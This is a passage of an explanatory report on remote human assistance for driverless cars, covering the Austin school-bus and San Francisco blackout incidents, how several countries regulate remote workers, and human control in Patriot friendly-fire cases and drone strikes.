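Tesla has not disclosed its latency, so the second row only illustrates the effect of the limit. Nearly 7 metres is still longer than a car, and that distance matters a great deal if a pedestrian is walking in front of the vehicle.

McNamara told Markey that a message's route through the network matters much more than physical distance, and that Waymo's two American sites have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both are right, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels under 3 metres in the extra time for a round trip, and about five times as far during the one-second reaction.

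A delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when an agent is advising a stopped car, because the agent will spend much longer than that looking at the picture. The scene may change in the meantime. For example, a child could step off the kerb while the agent is typing. The driving system therefore checks the road again when it carries out the advice, as Waymo's car did when it waited for the cyclist. The companies say that their vehicles will pull over or stop safely if the connection fails altogether.

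This check works well when an agent proposes a path, because the system can compare the path with what the sensors detect and reject one that would hit a person or a wall. It works badly when the system sends an agent a question about what something is, since the system could not settle the question alone and may have nothing to compare the answer with.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central barrier. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law required drivers approaching from either direction to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*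 (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction, in the left eastbound lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the reply came, a fourth car drove by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

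The usual fears about remote assistance don't explain this mistake well. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, so a fraction of a second's delay in the video is an unlikely cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether the images were out of date, but the NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no. Perhaps the lights or stop arms were hard to see in the images, or the agent was careless.

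The car had behaved correctly until a human gave it advice, so a safeguard that relies on consulting a person can turn a safe stop into an illegal manoeuvre. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions, which remains true after Austin. Zoox went further and promised that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". No system could guarantee this when it relies on an operator to identify something, because it would have to identify the thing correctly itself to check the answer.

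Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it. But a flaw in Waymo's software or in its instructions to agents could recur across the fleet, while a human driver's error usually doesn't spread to other drivers. Austin's school district had reported repeated incidents since the start of the school year, and another followed two days after this one, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one more on 25 March.

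Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

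NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and its count does not separate mistakes by the software from mistakes by remote agents, which need different remedies. Better software might recognise the bus without an agent's help. But to address wrong answers from agents when the car still sends a question, Waymo would have to change the images agents see, their training or the rule for acting on a single reply.

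### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A blackout in San Francisco tested the other weak point, the number of requests that a pool of agents can handle. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars also sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment.

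Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that traffic signals began failing at noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 pm, requests to remote agents rose far above their normal level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited for a reply at junctions with failed signals, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

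Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so several accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and crews had to collect the rest. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

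Neither figure measures how long the worst stoppages lasted. The public broadcaster KQED reports in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. City staff called the hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and the mayor eventually contacted the company's executives himself. The county transport authority, SFCTA, found that at least three Waymo vehicles had obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters encountered blocked roads on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

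Waymo was slow to release its stoppage figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January hearing at which a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of obstructing first responders. The company had claimed that the figures were confidential, but published them three weeks later.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Each car acted cautiously, as its designers intended. But the same cause triggered this caution in all the cars, so they all drew on the same pool of agents.

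Judging by rough arithmetic, a shortage of agents may be only part of the explanation. If 350 cars had sent a request at the same instant, and all 70 agents had been free to answer and had taken 30 seconds per request, they would have cleared the queue in two and a half minutes. In practice, fewer agents would have been available and each car would soon have reached another dark junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that delays might also grow because companies sort and assign requests badly when they have too many. Some robotaxis that evening were blocking others, and answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone has moved the first. Smith was speculating soon after the event, and Waymo has attributed the delays only to the surge in requests.

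Smith also pointed out that if the power cut had brought down the mobile networks, the cars could not have received any advice, so more agents would not have helped.

Waymo's fixes mostly reduce the need for people. It now has an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo staff told city supervisors that they had also improved staffing for large incidents, but could not say how many people they had added. This did not reassure the city. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

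Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but also more cars crossing dark junctions without anyone checking. Waymo can safely drop many of the requests if agents almost always confirmed what the car was about to do. If agents often stopped the car, the company has reduced congestion but raised the risk of collisions.

### Is a remote assistant driving?

Waymo has an outside audit to support its position that its onboard system always does the driving. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and confirmed that the work met the definition of remote assistance in guidelines written by an industry consortium. Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows the industry's definition, but it doesn't answer Koopman's objection, which is to the definition itself.

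Koopman thinks a single human input can be enough to make someone a driver, and he argues that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. In his view, a Waymo car that needs a person to complete its interpretation of the road has arguably dropped to SAE Level 2, and it returns to Level 4 tens of seconds later when it continues without help.

The Austin case gives his argument some force. Recognising a school bus and its signals is part of driving, and when the car could not do it confidently, a person in Michigan did it instead and got it wrong. But Level 2 is still an odd description of what happened, because a Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and can brake. The remote agent lacked most of a driver's powers. The agent answered one question and had no way to notice, a moment later, that the car was passing a line of waiting children.

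Smith classifies the car differently, based on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 arguably fits better, because the system depends on a person to resolve the situation. J3016 allows a stop in the lane to count as a minimal risk condition, and Smith has spent four years pressing for a stricter minimum. Under his test, the same car might be Level 4 on a quiet street and Level 3 at a dark junction in San Francisco.

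The companies don't always describe remote staff as dispensable. In comments to California's regulator in February 2026, Tesla referred to the "safety- and sometimes time-sensitive nature" of the work. That description may be truer of Tesla than of other companies, because its remote staff can take over the controls. But it is hard to reconcile with Tesla's assurance to Markey a month later that its system is designed to drive safely without remote assistance.

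Koopman thinks the more important question is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. Waymo's safety record measures this combined safety. Over its first 127 million miles without a driver on board, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. Because remote assistants were part of that operation, the figure does not show how safe the cars would be without them.

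## How does traffic law define the person behind a driverless vehicle?

Traffic law places most of its duties on the driver, so whether a remote assistant is driving has legal consequences. A driver must hold a licence, stay sober and watch the road, and after a crash must stop, give a name and help anyone who is hurt. A licence is evidence that someone knows the rules and can handle a vehicle. Limits on alcohol and phone use concern the driver's condition at the time, and helping the injured requires somebody at the scene.

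When no one is in the driver's seat, the law must assign each of the driver's duties to someone else, or the duty lapses. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. California has since rewritten its rules, which define the driver of an autonomous vehicle as the person who drives or physically controls it when it is not in autonomous mode. Under this definition, a robotaxi has no driver while its software is driving.

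Governments regulate vehicles without a driver in different ways. Germany and Japan created a new role that a human must fill. The United Kingdom makes a licensed company responsible for journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. California puts most duties on the manufacturer but also sets conditions for individual remote workers.

### A treaty that required a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic binds most European countries, but not the United States, Japan or China. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they met UN technical rules or the driver could override them or switch them off. This allowed driver assistance but still assumed that the vehicle had a driver.

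Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, goes further by treating the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on operating such vehicles. The article neither gives the software a driver's duties nor requires a remote human, and leaves both matters to each country. It has effect only within that country's territory, so a robotaxi that lawfully travels without a driver in one country could be breaking the law in another.

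Germany passed its law a year before Article 34bis took effect. *German regulatory framework and provisions* (2024), a presentation on the law, connects the German framework with the Convention's requirements and with a 2018 resolution by the UN's road safety forum. A human who can switch off the automated driving at any moment keeps some of the control that the Convention's older text demanded, even though nobody is steering.

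### What the new UN rules leave open

The Vienna Convention covers conduct on the road, while other UN agreements cover how manufacturers build vehicles and how authorities approve them. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that a system meets them.

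The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules.

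Neither version defines remote staff. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a paper submitted to the UN working group, the regulation refers to "remote" 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The paper proposes distinguishing monitoring, assistance and intervention, and clarifying which of them the regulation covers. The group itself lists remote assistance among the topics that the original versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

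In its guidance document, the group had conceded that members could not agree on definitions. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace that passage with an explanation that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the system needs support with tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task.

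This explanation is hard to reconcile with the usual definitions. The dynamic driving task includes tactical functions, which are decisions that take seconds, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic or overtaking. A system that needs help with these decisions is having trouble with part of a task it supposedly performs in full. One can defend the wording by saying that the human only suggests and the system decides, but this defence is weaker when the system cannot check the human's answer, as with the school bus in Austin.

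The European Union has more precise wording. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles and defines a "remote intervention operator", whom a manufacturer may include in its safety design. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed this operator to:

- activate, restart or deactivate the automated driving system
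- ask it to bring the vehicle to a safe stop
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill
- after such a stop, ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h
- change the route or stopping points, and help passengers

The operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the system performs the driving task throughout. Tesla's remote driving, in which a person controls the car at up to 16 km/h, would fall outside this role. Waymo's tool for clearing a traffic lane moves a car at about 3 km/h, which is within the speed limit, but it would qualify only if the system was still doing all of the driving.

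A delayed picture matters much less when the operator confirms a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but the operator can still give the wrong answer. The regulation, which the Commission has since amended, also lets member states decide how such vehicles may operate in traffic, so a manufacturer with EU approval for a vehicle may still have to follow national rules on who supervises it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

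*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's law as the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles. The law has applied since 28 July 2021 and permits driverless vehicles in defined operating areas, which the responsible state authority must approve. Nobody has to be on board, but a "technical supervisor" must be able to intervene. *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), from the German law firm Luther, stresses that the supervisor must be a natural person, so a company can't hold the post.

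The supervisor's job depends on what the vehicle must do for itself. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the vehicle must be able to follow traffic rules on its own and have an accident avoidance system. It must also alert the supervisor immediately if it malfunctions, and the supervisor must be able to deactivate it at any time. If it can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk state.

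From that state, the vehicle can propose a way to continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it if the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must still not carry out a manoeuvre that would put people at risk.

CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, describes a supervisor who must monitor the vehicle. But the Act requires a vehicle that can drive without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor is on call and the vehicle must alert them to problems. This avoids relying on sustained attention, but the supervisor may never learn of a mistake that the vehicle fails to detect.

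Germany sets strict qualification requirements for the individual supervisor. The ordinance accompanying the Act, as issued in 2022, required an engineering degree or similar technical qualification, training and a driving licence. The vehicle's owner must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

German law treats steering a vehicle remotely as a different activity from approving its manoeuvres. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers vehicles that a person steers from outside with remote-control equipment. A company that wanted the same employee to approve manoeuvres and steer would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

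### Licensed companies in Britain, supervisors in Japan

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between journeys with and without a responsible person on board. A "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the automated feature is engaged. The user-in-charge must be fit and licensed to drive and must take over when the vehicle issues a "transition demand", much like the fallback-ready user at Level 3.

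A robotaxi without a user-in-charge needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which is normally a company rather than an individual. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, and it must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the work. The Act leaves most details about the operator's staff to regulations, including where they work and how many vehicles each may oversee. The government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, after smaller passenger pilots.

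The Act's definition of autonomous travel also depends, unusually, on how closely staff watch the vehicle. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company that assigned someone to watch each car, ready to brake, could not call that car self-driving, even though the closer supervision might make an immature system safer.

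Australia's National Transport Commission has also proposed putting the main duty on a company. The business responsible for the automated system would have to make remote operation as safe as is reasonably practicable, or another party could take on that responsibility. The proposal treats remote driving and remote assistance as separate activities and includes specific measures for the risks of remote driving.

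Japan still gives an individual a legal role in driverless services. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services that have a permit from the prefectural public safety commission. The permit holder must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who may travel in the vehicle or work remotely. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because they do not drive, but the permit holder must train them.

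A remote supervisor in Japan must keep checking that the equipment showing the vehicle and its surroundings works, and must end the automated operation if it doesn't. This duty is narrower than watching the road for hazards. Japanese law also divides a driver's duties after a crash between two people, because a remote worker can't pull anyone out of a wrecked car. The supervisor contacts the emergency services, and the company sends another member of staff to the scene.

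### California's two kinds of remote worker

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its driverless-vehicle rules. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time. A remote assistant advises a vehicle that needs help and can give it new goals or tasks, but does not drive it. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the same requirements for these workers in commercial services.

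The two jobs have different entry requirements. A remote driver needs a DMV permit and must have held a licence for at least three years, with no more than one violation point and no fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten years rules a person out. The manufacturer must assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce that risk. A remote driver of a heavy commercial vehicle must also obey limits on working hours and be tested for drugs and alcohol.

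The DMV's rules require a remote assistant to have a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request. The section on assistants does not require a permit or a driving-record check, limit working hours, or regulate alcohol use. Assistants therefore do some of a driver's work, interpreting the road, without the duties these rules could have imposed to be sober and rested, as any ordinary driver must be. An employer might still impose those duties.

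Those rules also do not specify where the assistant must work or which country must issue the licence. Manufacturers must record the licence number and the "jurisdiction of issuance", which suggests that the DMV expected some licences to come from elsewhere. Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold local licences, appear to satisfy the wording.

The California DMV requires manufacturers to describe how they assign requests to assistants and how they decide how many assistants must be available, but it did not set a number of vehicles per assistant. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or weather conditions when safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It could use this power to shrink a fleet that had become too large for its staff, but probably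 only after something had gone wrong.

The rules are more exact about emergencies. From 1 July 2026, a company that applies to test driverless cars must certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher had waited 53 minutes for an answer. Remote assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. During a traffic stop, they must obey the police and may make the vehicle move only if an officer directs them to.

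According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department rewrote its definitions of both jobs to match SAE International's J3016 after companies complained that its proposals did not fit industry standards. This brought an ambiguity in J3016 into law. Because recognising objects counts as driving, someone who tells a car that a bus has its red lights flashing is arguably performing "part" of the driving task, but is also giving advice about a situation the car cannot manage, which is an assistant's job.

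The second reading is probably right. Almost any useful advice to a stuck car helps it recognise something or plan a manoeuvre. If giving such advice made someone a remote driver, the assistant category that the DMV created would cover hardly anyone.

### China's limit of three vehicles

China is the only one of these countries with a fixed national ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles, which applies to fully automated taxis. Trial guidelines issued by the Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow these taxis to rely on remote officers in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. Officers must hold the occupational qualification for their type of transport and be able to deal with emergencies. City rules add further conditions. Shenzhen has had its own regulations since 2022, and Beijing's took effect in April 2025.

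A ratio is easy to check, and it limits how many vehicles can be waiting for help. Under China's ratio of one officer to three vehicles, each officer would have at most three cars to deal with, even if the whole fleet asked for help at once. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers when all its vehicles were in service, whereas Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of roughly that size.

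Applying the same limit to every service is harder to justify. Coventry University's research suggests that three vehicles per person may be too few even for someone who monitors them continuously, and someone who only waits for requests could handle far more on a normal day. A fixed ratio also doesn't reward companies for building cars that need less help.

The table compares the roles. "No fixed number" means the main law sets no limit, although an authority may consider staffing when it grants a permit.

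| Law and role | When must there be one? | Qualifications | Location | Vehicles per person | Continuous watching | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | For every driverless service | Technical qualification, training, driving licence | The Act names no place | No fixed number | Not required | Approve a manoeuvre; deactivate the automated driving |
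| UK: user-in-charge | When the approved feature requires one | Licensed and fit to drive | In the vehicle | One | Not required, but must respond to a demand to take over | Take over the driving |
| UK: staff of a licensed operator | When no user-in-charge is on board | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Not with a view to immediate intervention | Respond to problems; details left to regulations |
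| Japan: operation supervisor | For every permitted Level 4 service | Training; no driving licence | On board or remote | No fixed number | Must check that monitoring equipment works | End the automated operation |
| California: remote assistant | When the company uses remote assistance | Driving licence, training, certification by type of request | No rule | Company explains its method | Not required | Advise, set new goals, stop the vehicle |
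| California: remote driver | When the company uses remote driving | DMV permit, three years' licence, good record, training | No rule | No fixed number | Yes, while driving | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| China: remote safety officer (taxis) | When a fully automated taxi has no officer on board | Occupational qualification, training | Remote, if the city agrees | Three at most | City rules vary | Deal with emergencies |

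Most of these laws do not require one person to watch a moving vehicle for hours, which fits the evidence on attention. They differ much more on who is competent to help. The same worker might need an engineering qualification in Germany, an ordinary driving licence in California and no licence at all in Japan. Germany treats the work as technical oversight, while California treats it as advice from someone who knows how to drive. In Japan, the supervisor mainly has to recognise when a service must stop and call for help.

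### No federal rule in the United States

American states license drivers and write traffic laws, while the federal government regulates vehicle design. Federal regulators wrote many vehicle standards on the assumption that a human would be driving. In October 2018 guidance, the Department of Transportation said it would adapt its definitions of "driver" and "operator" so that they could include an automated system. That removed an obstacle to vehicles without a human driver, but it did not settle who would take on the driver's other duties.

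The federal government still has no standards for remote operations. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted this gap in a 2026 report and urged policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. It argued that the standards should be stricter for a vehicle with nobody on board than for one with a human backup behind the wheel. Without federal standards, each company has in effect decided how much delay to allow, how many staff to use and whether to accept foreign licences, subject to state requirements.

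Bills in Congress have focused on the vehicle. In February 2026 a House subcommittee considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to have a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case can cover remote staff. In California, it must describe their training, what they can see, and the average and maximum delays in their link to the vehicle. But each company makes its own argument for why its arrangements are safe, so two companies could argue successfully for quite different ones.

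The new UN rules may not fill the gap either, even if a country adopts them in full, because they do not clearly define remote staff. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2026 to help form the US position on the rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), once the UN forum approves a regulation, each country in the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it. A country that concludes it cannot do so must notify the forum and give its reasons.

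States can still regulate trucks' remote drivers by applying the federal rules for drivers in the cab. California applies the rules on licences and working hours to remote drivers but not to remote assistants, so a 12-hour shift like those Aurora's staff work would not break any limit in the DMV's rules for assistants.

### May the car cross the line?

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a broken-down van on a two-way street and can get past only by crossing the solid centre line. It sends a query to a worker in another country about whether it may cross, and the worker answers yes.

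In Britain, the Highway Code allows a human driver to cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The worker's answer therefore doesn't need to authorise a breach of traffic law, but it must be right about the facts, such as whether a van has broken down or is waiting in a queue. The worker is not a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. If the worker only answers the question, the licensed operator is responsible for handling the problem. The Act doesn't prevent the operator from employing someone abroad, though the regulations could.

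If the British car's worker uses a joystick to steer round the van, the worker becomes a driver, because an individual is controlling the vehicle and it is no longer travelling autonomously. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 2023 that Britain prohibit remote driving from abroad until suitable international agreements are in place, because British police and courts would struggle to enforce the law against the driver. Under such a ban, a worker abroad could lawfully advise the car but not steer it.

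German law gives the worker's approval more weight. If crossing the line would break traffic law, the car must first put itself into a minimal risk state. It may then propose crossing, and a technical supervisor may approve the manoeuvre after judging that it would not endanger anyone. The approval is valid only if the worker holds that post and has the required qualifications. A call-centre employee with an ordinary driving licence could not give valid approval, even after seeing the same pictures and reaching the same sensible judgement. The Act's definition of the supervisor does not depend on location, so the worker's qualifications matter more than whether they are abroad.

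In California, the worker who tells the car to go round the van is probably neither a driver nor a supervisor. The instruction is advice, which a trained assistant with a valid licence may give from anywhere. But the DMV gives assistants no power to waive traffic law. A company testing driverless cars must certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code, except when a departure is necessary to make people safer. Moving out of the path of fast traffic might meet that exception, but getting a passenger to work on time would not.

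If the worker steered the car round the van instead, California would require the worker to have a DMV permit and a good driving record, which an assistant may not have. Under Koopman's broader view of driving, those requirements would be relevant even if the worker only said yes. He argues that if remote workers are drivers, someone has to answer questions about qualification, licensing, jurisdiction and accountability. Under the narrower reading, the company has to answer most of those questions.

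According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, Californian police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. An officer who saw the car cross the line illegally could now issue one. The worker abroad would not receive a notice and has no permit from the DMV, which issues none to remote assistants. If the worker's answer was careless, the DMV therefore has to act against the manufacturer, for instance by restricting its fleet.

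## What does a human still decide when an autonomous weapon attacks?

A remote worker who advises a robotaxi usually has time to look, because the car has stopped. People who operate weapons often have much less time. The crew of an air defence battery may have a minute to decide whether the symbol on the screen is a missile. A drone pilot may lose the radio link just before the drone reaches its target, so has to decide earlier. An officer who reviews targets that software proposes can refuse any of them, but may have so many to review that each gets only a glance.

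### Two ways to run a Patriot battery

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. A human supervises both modes, but in automatic mode Patriot fires if that person hesitates.

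Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a lower, busier part of the sky, where objects are easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army came away confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned about it in a 1992 paper, without effect, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

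### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew of a nearby Patriot missile battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

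The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors found by the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the instructions for flying without a working transponder.

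The eighth factor was the crew's training. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own inquiry. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The British inquiry found that a working transponder would have prevented the loss, so Brookings goes a little too far in judging that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause it. But the crew's minute to decide was also less useful than it sounds, because they had only one symbol, one unanswered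 query and nobody with a better view to ask.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

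Central Command's public summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version people decided to fire based on bad information, whereas in Hawley's the officer did not know he was deciding to fire. The summary is too brief to show which version is right. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it mentions breaches of launch procedure but does not describe them.

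The inquiries also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in that campaign (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged the missile defence a substantial success, and noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while only nine missiles needed engaging. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%, but when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a rate that low can mean that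 a large share of shots hit friendly aircraft.

The board wanted operators to have more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the F/A-18 was lost, forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before anyone can get approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm that time. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, though it did not lengthen their training much.

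### When the link fails

The missing communications equipment separated the Patriot crew only from their headquarters, whereas a drone pilot who loses the radio link loses control of the weapon itself. In Ukraine, both sides jam drones' radio signals. The link is often weakest near the target, where the defender may have jammers and buildings or hills block the signal to a low-flying drone.

With autonomous final guidance, the pilot flies the drone close to the target, picks the target out on the video and locks on. Software then follows that object in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, with or without a link to the pilot. The human has selected the specific target, so the drone works much like a homing missile, and the US definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover it. If a drone instead searches for a target by itself after losing its link, the last human decision is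 to launch it, with whatever limits on place, time and type of target someone set beforehand.

Even the final approach can be long enough for the scene to change. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link to the pilot 500 metres from a parked lorry. It will hit the lorry 20 seconds later. In that time, a person could leave a house and walk 28 metres to the lorry. The pilot would not see this or be able to intervene.

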